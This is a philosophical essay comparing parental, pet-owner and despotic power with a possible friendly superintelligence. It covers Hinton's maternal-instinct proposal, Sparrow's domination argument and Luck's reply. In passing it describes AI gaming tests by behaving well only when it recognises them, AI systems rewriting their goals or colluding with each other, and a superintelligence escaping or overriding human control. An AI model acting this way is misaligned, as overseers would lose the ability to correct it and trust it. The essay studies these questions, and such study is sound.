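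Locke derived parents' power from their duty to feed and teach children who can't yet reason, which they can't do without giving orders. A father who abandons his son therefore loses his power over him, and a foster-father who takes the boy in gains it. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1886, when it derived Congress's power over Native nations from a duty to protect them, but it left out Locke's limits. For Locke, parents have no power over a child's life, or over property that the child has earned or received from others. Their authority ends when the child can understand the law and follow it, which English law presumed to happen at 21. A grown son owes his parents lifelong gratitude and respect, but not obedience.

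Locke thought a guardian's power lasts as long as the person under it is unable to reason, so people who never gain that ability stay under the government of others. He wasn't much worried about abuse, because he thought God had made parents so tender that they were more likely to be too soft than too harsh.

### Keeping a child's options open

A parent can do lasting damage well before a child turns 21. Joel Feinberg addressed this in a 1980 essay on what he called the child's right to an open future. He argued that adult rights a small child can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion, are held in trust for her until she grows up, and that other people can violate them in the meantime. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum 2014) quotes his example of a two-month-old baby who can't yet walk down a pavement. Anyone who cut off her legs would already be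 violating her right to do so. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg's trustee protects such rights partly against the child herself, who might happily give up school at ten.

Millum thinks the argument fails. Cutting off a baby's legs violates her present right not to be injured, so the example doesn't establish a further right concerning her future. Respecting someone's autonomy also means respecting what he decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby has made no decisions to respect. Feinberg also gave no way to choose which options parents must keep open, so he seems to require as many as possible. That is implausible, because a girl who practises the violin for four hours a day is giving up her chance to be a gymnast. *No right to an open future* reaches a similar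 conclusion, that a child's ordinary interests and rights already cover whatever is sound in the idea.

These are good objections to a maximally open future, but they don't refute what Millum calls the weak version, which protects only a child's growing capacity to make decisions. He finds it too uncontroversial to settle arguments about schooling or medicine, but it does rule out a guardian keeping his ward childish.

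### Why good parents still dominate

The political philosopher Anca Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that even loving parents dominate their children. Pettit defines domination in terms of a person's choices, which barely applies to a newborn, so Gheaus defines it in terms of interests. On her account, parents dominate a child if they could set back the child's interests with impunity, even if they never would. A child's interests include food, safety and affection, but also learning to run her own life and making the decisions she is already old enough to make.

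Gheaus doesn't think anyone could remove all of this power without hurting children. A father makes countless small decisions every day and can't weigh his daughter's interests in each one. He also shares a life with her, and sometimes the family goes to a museum because he likes museums. Their closeness wouldn't survive constant monitoring or constant self-censorship on his part. So a child needs people around her who have some power to act against her interests, though she doesn't need them to use it. Parents can't solve the problem by giving the power up, either. In *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus observes that a benevolent slave-owner can free his slaves, but a parent who handed a child over to the state wouldn't be helping her.

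Gheaus concludes that societies should keep this domination to the minimum that good care requires. She mainly objects to the parents' monopoly, which lets them dismiss a nanny whom the child loves, or move to another city and cut the child off from everyone she knows. Gheaus would stop parents from shutting trustworthy adults out of a child's life except for the child's own sake. She suggests compulsory day care and secular godparents, so that every child has someone besides her parents to turn to.

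Another political theorist, John Ferejohn, had suggested relying on parents' virtue. Gheaus replies that the figures on abuse, neglect and runaway children show how often virtue fails. One can accept her reasoning about monopoly while doubting that governments should assign godparents, because a child who depends wholly on her parents has nobody to tell if they hurt her.

### A government like a father

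Locke and Gheaus accept some parental power because children can't yet look after themselves. In *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right* (1793), Immanuel Kant imagined a government with the same power over adults and called it "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its ruler would be as benevolent as a father, but his subjects would have to wait for him to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness would make him want them to be happy at all.

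Kant objected that these subjects would have no rights, much like the people of Nowheresville, since everything they enjoyed would come from the ruler's goodwill. He didn't claim that they would be miserable. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, Kant's despot treats the country as his property and its citizens as children. A "patriotic" ruler, whom Kant preferred, treats them as independent people who can work out their own happiness.

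Kant also thought that kind guardians make themselves seem necessary. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he wrote that people find it comfortable to let a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, and that their guardians make sure most of them see growing up as dangerous. But in the 1793 essay he wrongly grouped women with children as disqualified by nature from voting.

### Mothers instead of assistants

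Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 and began warning about the dangers of AI. He told a conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025 that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

Hinton argued in his speech that companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways round any control. He said they might manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only known case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, he said, is "a mother being controlled by her baby", according to Egan's CNN report, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He therefore wanted developers to build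 "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would still care about people after it became smarter than them.

Hinton has repeated the proposal several times. In Toronto in 2026 he said AIs must care more about people than about themselves. BetaKit reported that he showed a slide about AI wanting humans to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential". He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

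On 20 October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub raised in a family's home that may eat them when it grows up. He doesn't think people can get rid of AI, because it is too useful. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports Hinton's answer to the worry that an AI able to rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instinct. He said a mother whose baby cries at night may long to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

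Besides proposing maternal instincts for AI, he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists who want a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his Las Vegas speech that he had framed the problem wrongly. She called for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency", and said that nobody should ever choose to give up their dignity. Li was talking about AI as a tool, however powerful, and if it stays one, people don't need it to have maternal instincts. Hinton was talking about a time when people can no longer control AI, and Li didn't explain how they would keep their agency then. But she did identify agency as something his proposal gives up, since even a well-loved baby decides almost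 nothing.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was "a simplified version" of his own approach, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn*. LeCun wants engineers to build AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. The main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, and he compares such built-in goals to animal instincts, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggested. His AI would take orders, while Hinton's would look after people as it thought best, because Hinton expects that giving AI orders will stop working.

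LeCun had also questioned whether intelligence puts anyone in charge. In 2024, Futurism reported his remark that political and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. If so, a baby and its mother aren't the only example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. But a president can dismiss her economists, and they aren't so much smarter that she couldn't follow their explanations.

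Nobody has yet demonstrated a method for giving an AI maternal instincts. Hinton admitted in 2025 that he didn't know how to do it technically. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* noted that researchers still had no reliable way to make a superintelligent system consistently put human safety first. It would also be hard to tell whether a method had worked, because an AI that recognises a test may behave well just to pass it. Hinton warned of this at Starmus, calling it the "Volkswagen effect" after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests.

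His example of the tired mother doesn't make this easier. An AI would have the same reason to keep its goal whether it cared about people or about something slightly different. A mother who wanted above all for her child to need her might hold on to that wish just as firmly.

### What a cry can do

If somebody did build the instinct, humanity would have roughly as much control over AI as a baby has over her mother, which is less than Hinton's phrase suggests. A baby's cry gets her mother out of bed because the mother can't bear to hear it. The baby isn't claiming a right when she cries, because she doesn't know she has any.

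A baby does have claims on her mother, at least if Raz is right that her interests are enough to create them. A mother who feels nothing when her baby cries still owes the baby food, and other adults can make her provide it or take the baby away. If humanity had only an AI's maternal instinct to rely on, it would have nothing to fall back on when the instinct failed.

Maternal feeling sometimes fails. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment to her newborn depends partly on her circumstances, including how much help she can expect, and that mothers in desperate conditions have abandoned babies in large numbers. Engineers would have to give AI a more dependable maternal instinct than the one humans evolved.

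A baby also controls very little by crying. She can get herself fed, changed and held, but she can't stop her mother from emigrating, and her mother decides what each cry means. Humans could tell an AI what they wanted and why, but the mother of a three-year-old overrules many clearly expressed wishes for the child's own good. An AI with her instincts might forbid mountaineering to keep people safe, just as she puts a gate across the stairs.

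### Courts and grandmothers

Hinton noted in Las Vegas that mothers feel social pressure, as well as instinct, to look after their babies. That pressure comes from other people. A grandmother may notice that the baby is thin, a doctor may ask about bruises, and a court can remove the child. Most countries, though not the United States, have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains. These adults are about as capable as the mother, so they have a fair chance of noticing when she is lying or mistaken.

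Human inspectors would be much less likely to succeed with a superintelligence. If Hinton's analogy about sweets is right, it could talk them into almost anything. The containment body he supports would probably have to do most of its work before AI became too capable for it to contain.

Hinton also said in Toronto that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. That would give humanity several guardians, much as Gheaus wants every child to have several carers. But Gheaus is wary of leaving a child's care to a group of closely related people, and wants other carers whom the parents can't shut out. A dozen copies of one AI model, or several models trained in the same way by one company, would be more like a family that shuts outsiders out. AIs from rival makers might check one another better, unless they found it easier to make a deal with each other.

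### Growing up

Parents' power over their children is easier to accept because it ends. Hinton's slide about people's "rather limited potential" suggests that humans, the babies in his analogy, would never grow up, because the machines would still be far ahead however much people learned.

Locke, however, would not have counted adults as babies. To be free in his sense, a person needs enough reason to understand the law and live by it, but doesn't need to reason as well as his neighbour. Locke allowed that some people far surpass others in ability and merit, but denied that this gave them authority over the rest. Most adults already meet his test, and they would still meet it if something cleverer than them arrived.

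Hinton seems somewhat sympathetic to this view. In his Starmus talk he said that people give chickens no rights because they think themselves more intelligent than chickens. ABC Color reports that in an earlier panel at the festival he questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more rights, because humans may soon no longer be the most intelligent.

On Locke's view, a superintelligence would have no right to take parental charge of adults, and one that did would closely resemble Kant's benevolent despot. Hinton could reply that his concern is survival, not authority, and that people who would otherwise be dead should put up with a kind despot. The reply is serious because a town under siege may reasonably accept a protector it never chose. But the town can expect the siege to end, whereas people would need the AI's kindness for as long as it was more powerful than they were.

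A good mother might give up her power anyway. Human mothers generally want their children to manage without them, and an AI with the best mothers' instincts would try to keep people capable of governing themselves. It might advise them and leave the decision to them, as in supported decision-making. But human parents don't choose when their power ends. In most countries the law ends it when the child turns 18, even if a mother considers her son hopelessly immature. Designers might try to build a similar date into an AI, if they ever learned how to build in the instinct. Without such a date, people would be in the position of the girl whose trust ends only when her trustee judges her ready.

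## Pets and kind owners, and whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

Unlike most children, a pet never outgrows its guardian's power. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, as saying that once computers took control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Minsky later disputed another quotation in the article, about how soon such machines would arrive, but people still repeat the line about pets.

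Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet" and have machines look after them all the time, according to *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024). He added that he had begun feeding his own dog fillet steak, on the principle of treating others as he would want to be treated.

### What is wrong with being a pet

Most legal systems treat a dog as property, though they forbid her owner to torture her. He can sell her, and in Britain and most of the United States he can have a vet put her down even if she is healthy. A loved dog may still eat and sleep better than many people.

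Gary Francione, an American law professor, thinks that cruelty laws can't do much for animals while the law treats them as property, because a court that weighs an owner's interests against those of something he owns will nearly always favour the owner. He would therefore give every animal that can feel a right not to be property. He objects to keeping pets even when their owners treat them perfectly. In a 2016 essay, he and Anna Charlton, who shared their home with six rescued dogs, argued that people have bred dogs to be docile and to depend on humans all their lives, even for permission to relieve themselves. They would look after the dogs now alive but stop breeding more. They wrote that they would let dogs die out even if only two were left and every puppy could be sure of a home as good as theirs.

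The Canadian writers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree with Francione that animals shouldn't be property, but they think he is wrong about dependence. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they point out that people brought Africans to America by force, and that the right remedy was to make their descendants citizens rather than stop them from having any. They propose citizenship for domesticated animals too. Wild animals would count as sovereign communities with their own territory, and city foxes and pigeons as something like resident foreigners.

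Donaldson and Kymlicka prefer citizenship to wardship because a guardian only has to keep a ward safe and well. A citizen belongs to the community, which must count her interests when it decides what is good for everyone, and she has some influence on its rules. A dog can show which people, food and walks she likes, and someone who knows her well can tell others what she wants. Donaldson and Kymlicka took this idea from the disability movement, and the person who speaks for the dog resembles the facilitator that Bach and Kerzner proposed for adults who can't explain their wishes. Citizenship also gives a dog duties, such as learning not to bite.

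They seem to be right about dependence, for much the same reasons as Kittay. Needing someone to fill her bowl doesn't humiliate a dog. But her citizenship would still be a gift from people, who would write its terms, interpret her wishes and decide how many dogs there should be. She could do nothing if they changed their minds. Francione's complaint is stronger when applied to this power than to her need for care.

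The contentment of dogs is also weak evidence that their position is good, because people have bred them for thousands of years to like living with people. A machine that managed human affairs for several generations might likewise produce humans who liked being managed. Wozniak's prediction would then come true, but that would not show he was right to welcome it.

An adult kept as a pet would also lose the ability to vote, sign contracts, sue and move to another country, none of which a dog has ever had. A person can therefore think a pet dog's life is perfectly dignified and still not want to live that way.

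### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that what is wrong with being a pet is the owner's power, however kindly the owner uses it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory of domination to the hope that engineers can make a superintelligence friendly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free, and a free person has no master, not even a kind one.
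2. One party is another's master if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does.
3. Power to interfere is arbitrary unless the people it affects can challenge its use and stop it if they aren't convinced.
4. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice, and people could not stop it.
5. Making a superintelligence friendly would change what it wanted to do but not what it could do.
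6. A friendly superintelligence would therefore be humanity's master, and people have a strong reason not to build one.

Critics might reply that a friendly AI would interfere only when that was good for people, so its power wouldn't be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a dictator who acts only in his subjects' interests is still a dictator. He thinks a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and it must lose its power if they remain unconvinced, with overthrow as their last resort.

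Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has suggested that AI could let people decide what they want and then find the best way to achieve it. Sparrow accepts this for AI that people use as a tool. But a superintelligence would consult people only because it wished to, and nobody could make it continue.

Sparrow takes his claim that people couldn't stop a superintelligence from the writers he is criticising. They want AI to be friendly because they expect it to outwit any attempt to limit its power. Anyone who thinks friendliness is essential for this reason already accepts much of Sparrow's argument, though LeCun does not, because he expects guardrails to work.

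Sparrow doesn't claim to know whether a superintelligence is coming. In 2023 he jokingly asked why nobody was worrying about genetically modified, superintelligent tapirs, which seemed to him no more impossible than a superintelligent machine. The comparison is less convincing now, but his argument doesn't depend on when such a machine arrives.

He suspects that researchers have neglected the problem because they think people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. He also notes that technology fortunes have paid for some of the research. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received money from Peter Thiel's foundation, and the Future of Life Institute from Elon Musk. The funding may help explain why researchers pay so little attention to power, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about it.

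*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) develops the point about checking power. When an institution dominates people, Pettit's followers usually recommend reforming it, for instance by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. This can work for a central bank, whose unelected governors have great power over people's mortgages, because politicians can still understand the governors' decisions and overrule them. But if the power comes from a gap in ability, there is no official to replace. The paper concludes that Pettit didn't design his theory for this situation, and that extending it will probably take new theoretical work. Sparrow is less cautious and treats the theory as ready to use.

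### Looking a camera in the eye

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye. He says a superintelligence is unlikely to have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras won't reassure anyone. People would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. People would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Sparrow thinks many women and employees already know what it is like to guess at the moods of someone who can make trouble for them.

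He adds that people can't have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they won't be its equals. This conflates inequality of ability with inequality of power. A beginner can look a chess grandmaster in the eye without fear, although the grandmaster would beat her every time. Greater intelligence matters to the test only if it brings the power to interfere.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that the eyeball test can't establish who has power over whom. They compare it to checking whether a child has recovered from measles by seeing whether the spots have gone, which makes sense only if one already knows she had measles. Similarly, the test shows whether people have enough protection against someone already known to have power over them. Sparrow loses little by this, because he argues separately that a superintelligence would have such power.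 But he can't also use the fear he describes as proof of that power.

The result of the test may depend on what people know about the machine. If they were certain that nothing they said or did would turn it against them, they would gain nothing by flattering it. They would pander to it mainly if they were unsure, and their doubt would be understandable if they had no way to check.

### An AI that could never want to harm anyone

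Some researchers hope to build an AI that is guaranteed to stay friendly, one that would start out wanting to serve humanity and never want to change that. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions about freedom to their limits (Pettit's theory is called "republican" after the Roman republic). He still thinks people would be unfree, because if the machine ever did want to "eat" them, it could.

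For people to be free, he says, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. Pettit makes a similar distinction between being unwilling to do something and being unable to. Simpson (2017) reports in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit doesn't count a powerful person's moral convictions as protection for others, since malice or weakness of will may still lead him to act against those convictions, but does count an internal restraint that leaves him unable to act, such as a phobia. A violent man who is terrified of dogs can't bring himself to enter a yard with a dog in it, however angry he is. In the same way, an AI with something like a phobia of overriding people might not be their master.

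Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would really be an agent or intelligent. Luck persuasively replies that most people couldn't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks that makes them less than agents. But Luck allows that a machine might need so many limits of this kind that the doubt would return.

Sparrow's other doubts are more serious. It isn't clear that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and if the designers succeeded, they would make their own mistakes permanent. Sparrow cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI told to make paperclips that uses people as raw material because it doesn't know why anyone wanted the paperclips. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of human interests, and no ability to want anything else, would pursue that idea forever. People can amend a bad law, but they could change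 a machine's fixed desires only if they kept some power over it, and then they would have less need of the fixed desires.

Near the end of his paper, Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He insists only that they treat the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He doesn't say what the circumstances would be, but the most likely case is one in which people would otherwise die. He also says that the benefits people expect from friendly AI would have to be "spectacular indeed" to be worth their freedom, so he values freedom very highly but doesn't claim that nothing could outweigh it.

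It matters what people would be agreeing to. Simpson retells Pettit's example of someone who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only after he gives 24 hours' notice. On a bad evening she will stop him from doing what he wants, but she isn't his master, because the arrangement is his and he can end it. If he gave notice and she kept the key for a week because she thought it would do him good, she would be dominating him.

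People could accept being restrained by an AI on these terms without becoming its pets, but only if they could later end the restraint. If Sparrow is right about superintelligence, they couldn't. They would have a choice only at the start, and their children would never have one.

This is also a problem for Wozniak, who thinks he would enjoy being a pet. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) challenges Pettit with the case of people who think the domination they live under is consistent with their best interests. It does seem odd to tell a contented man that he has lost his freedom. But Wozniak might change his mind, and he would then find out whether he had stayed because he was content or because he could not leave.

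### Should anyone want God to exist?

Morgan Luck, another Australian philosopher, published a reply to Sparrow in the same journal the following year. He compares AI to a flight to show why the best possible outcome matters. Most people will board a plane that might crash, since it will probably land safely. But if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after several traumatic days, they would stay at home without needing to know the odds of a crash. Likewise, if becoming pets is the best that people can expect from superintelligence, and being a pet is bad, they can refuse it without knowing the odds of something worse.

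Luck then puts God in the place of the AI. He borrows a fairly minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes a being that can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would always know which action was best and nothing irrational would tempt it to do anything else.

Luck finds that each of Sparrow's points applies to this God. God's kindness wouldn't remove his power to interfere, and even a God who never intervened could do so if he chose. He might consult people before a flood, but they couldn't overthrow him if he ignored them. Nobody can look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that there is no God. Luck thinks this will surprise many people who like Pettit's idea of freedom, and that those who would welcome a God must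 reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Some people hope there is no God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he didn't want there to be a God, and the journalist Christopher Hitchens used to compare heaven to North Korea. Luck's parallel gives such people no reason to think better of a friendly AI, so Luck addresses the argument to people who would like God to exist.

Those people may have a reply that Luck doesn't fully explore. Swinburne's God can't want to do wrong, which makes him less like a kind dictator than like the AI that can't want to harm anyone. Sparrow accepts that such an AI would leave people free. Luck could answer that the best action might sometimes go against human interests, and that people would have no control over it. But the two cases still differ greatly in what people know. Swinburne derives God's goodness from his other attributes, so a believer who hopes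 for such a God is hoping for a good one, whereas engineers would have a powerful machine first and then have to find out whether it was good.

Luck also quotes Pettit's 1997 remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he had described. Luck suggests that Pettit may have been more open to such rulers than Sparrow is, but admits that the remark may have been rhetorical. The rhetorical reading seems more likely, since Pettit was worrying that his proposals might be too demanding for human beings.

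### The war on the aliens

Luck uses two imaginary futures to argue that people shouldn't want to be completely free. He doesn't claim that a friendly AI would leave them free. In both futures, humanity uses a friendly AI to transform itself, slides into extreme decadence despite the AI's efforts, and starts to fear that other civilisations will threaten its luxury. It decides to attack any aliens who have a superintelligence or are close to building one. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack.

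The second future is plainly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning that they have as much freedom as possible while something can still interfere for the right reasons. The right kind of AI would be reluctant to use its power to interfere. For example, Luck says it would clearly be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, and clearly right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

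However, the aliens are the ones who need protection in this story. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. His principle lets the AI stop the war but gives it no authority over how people live at home. The same is true of Luck's other examples of justified interference, because terrorists, rogue nations and parents who burn their children all have victims.

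Suppose humanity became just as decadent but left the aliens alone. People spend their days in artificial pleasures and no longer read, argue or raise children with much care. The AI decides that this is bad for them and switches the pleasures off. Stopping the war was obviously right, but this isn't, even to someone who finds such a life depressing. If Luck's examples supported ruling people for their own good, the two interventions should be equally obvious.

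Luck's one example of people ruled for their own good is children, who Gheaus argues need parents with some power to dominate them. But Luck explicitly declines to argue that humans are to a superintelligence as children are to their parents, and he says that children's vulnerability may justify benevolent domination in a way that doesn't apply to adults. He says only that people should want whatever amount of paternalism is warranted, which leaves open whether any is.

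Luck has shown that it may be good for someone to be able to stop humanity from doing terrible things to others. A republican like Pettit could accept this without accepting a master. Citizens want police who can stop a murder and courts that can hold the police to account. The aliens would have a strong claim to a say in any body that policed humanity's treatment of them.

In Luck's story, though, there is no such body. Humanity has gone wrong as a whole, so no human court would help, and the aliens don't know what is coming. A republican has to admit that the AI's unchecked power saves the aliens. But a machine strong enough to defeat a united humanity could do almost anything else to it. People can't give it just enough power to stop wars of extermination. They would be trusting it to use its power only on the right occasions, and Luck doesn't feel "particularly confident" that a friendly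 AI would be the right kind of agent for this.

### Three masters and a crowded café

Like Kolodny, other philosophers object to the theory of freedom that Sparrow relies on, on the grounds that somebody always has the ability to interfere. Thomas Simpson develops this objection with a story about a slave and three masters. No master acting alone is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are.

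In one version, a single master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help. The slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two, since either could decide to help. In the other version, all three are benevolent. The slave is now safer, but only because of what the masters happen to want, which Pettit says is no protection. So Simpson concludes that the slave is still dominated.

Everyone else would then be in the same position. Simpson imagines a young Dalit man, from the caste once called Untouchable, who draws water from a village well where higher-caste villagers would once have attacked him for it. The villagers have since rejected the caste system, and he no longer thinks about the danger. Yet they could still attack him together if they chose. If their power to do so makes him unfree, nobody who lives among other people can be free.

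Pettit can't simply deny that loose crowds have power, because he relies on the people to keep their government from becoming a master, by revolution if necessary. Simpson points out that people who can bring down a government can also crush any one of their neighbours. So the people dominate each citizen if they have this power, and the government dominates everyone if they don't.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the power to interfere only if its members are in a position to act together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two people who live nearby might both want to attack her and might be able to overpower her together. But if neither knows what the other wants, and they have no plan for meeting, they can't yet do it, and in a healthy society it would be risky to ask around. The situation is different when a Black man walks into a café full of white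 customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the customers know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will join in, so they dominate him even if nobody says anything.

By the same reasoning, citizens may be ready to act together against a government that cancels elections but not to gang up on a random individual. Lovett and Pettit think the habits and civic groups that make resistance possible would also make such persecution harder.

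This answer seems good for strangers in a park but less satisfying for the slave. Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters could easily reach an agreement, so he may have good reason to fear them. But in Lovett and Pettit's view, he is only at risk of domination until the masters agree. That distinction might not matter much to a slave who spends his days keeping three men in a good mood.

None of this does much to help defenders of a friendly superintelligence. A single AI wouldn't need accomplices, and thousands of copies with the same goals could presumably coordinate far more easily than two muggers. Simpson discusses an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer that is very close to Sparrow's AI. In it, a gentle giant with overwhelming power lives alone, gathers food and meditates. Kramer thinks the giant dominates the people around him without making them less free. Simpson says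 the giant can't be used to prove that republican freedom is impossible, because no such giants exist, but Sparrow is objecting to a plan to build an AI with similar power.

Simpson's conclusion is more useful to those who hope for friendly AI. He thinks people can be free even when others have power over them, provided those others are virtuous enough to leave them alone. If that is true of villagers, it might also be true of a machine. But the young man at the well is relying on many villagers, each fairly weak. If one returned to his old opinions, the others could restrain him. People under a superintelligence would be relying on one character, or on many copies of it, and nobody could step in if it changed.

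### How likely is interference?

Kramer and the political philosopher Ian Carter think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with her. The less likely anyone is to stop her if she tries to do something, the more that option adds to her freedom. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain how this view deals with a slave who flatters his master. The slave can go to market, and he can tell his master what he thinks of him, but if he speaks his mind he can't expect to be able to go to market afterwards. He is less free than a free man because he has fewer combinations of choices.

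Carter and Shnayderman think that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody is ever free, because there is always some chance that a group will seize the state and rule as it likes. They note that Pettit can set aside more ordinary dangers, such as a stranger with a kitchen knife, since the stranger would be punished in a well-run country. But they find it strange that someone who could be stabbed should still count as free because the police would arrest the killer afterwards.

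Republicans have answered with the example of a slave whose master is extremely unlikely ever to interfere. Carter and Kramer would apparently have to call him largely free. Liberals reply that such slaves are very rare, if they exist at all, and that such a slave would have no cause for constant fear and no one would have good reason to call him unfree. Liberals can fairly dismiss the example as unrealistic in human affairs. But researchers working on friendly AI are trying to create exactly this situation, in which a being has complete power over people and is almost certain not to misuse it.

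Lovett and Pettit also take probability into account. They accept that no protection is perfect, and want laws and institutions to make interference as unlikely as possible. But those safeguards have to work even if the powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely that is. A burglar alarm protects a house only if it would go off when a burglar came, and having honest neighbours is no substitute. By this standard, people would have no protection against a superintelligence they couldn't stop, even if the chance of its turning on them were one in a million.

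Liberals would still have their own objections to some friendly machines. An AI that constantly overruled people for their own good would be interfering with them, and Carter and Kramer would count each occasion as a loss of freedom. No one could estimate the chance that a superintelligence would turn hostile by studying earlier ones, the way insurers study past house fires. Kramer, whom Carter and Shnayderman quote, says that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress.

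Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer were disputing what republicans mean by freedom, not the policies they recommend. A liberal who takes Kramer's advice could oppose building a superintelligence for practical reasons without mentioning domination. The liberal and republican theories clearly differ only on a machine that is practically certain to leave people alone. Carter and Kramer would have to say that people living alongside it were almost entirely free, whereas Sparrow would call those people its pets.

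## Whether humanity could hold a claim against an AI steward

Even if Sparrow is right that a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master, it might still owe people something, just as a lawyer whom no court could overrule would still owe the grandmother's six-year-old her fund. People living under a machine they couldn't stop might be like the girl, or they might be like the painting, kept in excellent condition but owed nothing. That would depend partly on how the arrangement began and for whose sake the machine was looking after them.

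### Humanity's place in the trust

If people build a superintelligence to look after them and write down what it must do, humanity is both founder and beneficiary, like a woman who expects to lose her memory and puts her savings in trust for her own old age. She can demand that the trustee keep to her terms and show her the accounts. If she kept a power to cancel the trust, she can also take the money back. English law lets adult beneficiaries end a trust early if nobody else has an interest in it, whatever the founder wanted. A court established this in 1841, when it let Daniel Vautier, at 21, take stock that his great-uncle's will had tied up until he was 25.

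Few people would be in this position. A company or a government would probably write the machine's terms, and most people now alive would have no more say than the granddaughter had. They could still be beneficiaries, as she is, but they would have to live with somebody else's idea of what was good for them. They also couldn't end the trust as Vautier did, because later generations would have an interest in it and can't consent.

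A machine might instead preserve people for somebody else's sake. Its makers might want to keep humans comfortable as customers, or other machines might value humans as people value old cathedrals. The machine would then have duties regarding humans, but it would owe those duties to its makers or to the other machines.

Slaveholders in the American South often put enslaved men and women in trust for their daughters so that a son-in-law's creditors could not seize them. If a trustee let an enslaved man go hungry, the law treated his hunger as damage to the daughter's property. The trustee had failed in his duty to her, but he had also wronged the man, whatever the deed said. Similarly, if an AI steward kept people as property in trust for others, they would have no claim under the terms of the trust, but they could still demand whatever anyone owes to a person.

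People might also receive everything as a gift that the machine had no obligation to give. Their claims would then depend on the kind of gift. Someone who gives a friend a house can't take it back, but someone who lets a friend sleep in the spare room can ask the friend to leave. If a machine gave humanity the earth outright, taking it back would wrong people. If it only kept their power stations running, it could stop without wronging them, unless it had promised to continue or had led them to depend on it.

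### Wrongs without a remedy

Having a claim is different from being able to enforce it. A man robbed on an empty road has a claim against the robber even if nobody catches him. The people of South West Africa had no court to go to in 1966, but South Africa was still wronging them.

Even an unenforceable claim gives other people a reason to step in and makes resistance easier to justify. A conscientious guardian will also treat a breach as something to apologise for and put right. But the claim doesn't stop the guardian from being a master, so people could be right that an AI owed them a great deal and still have to flatter it.

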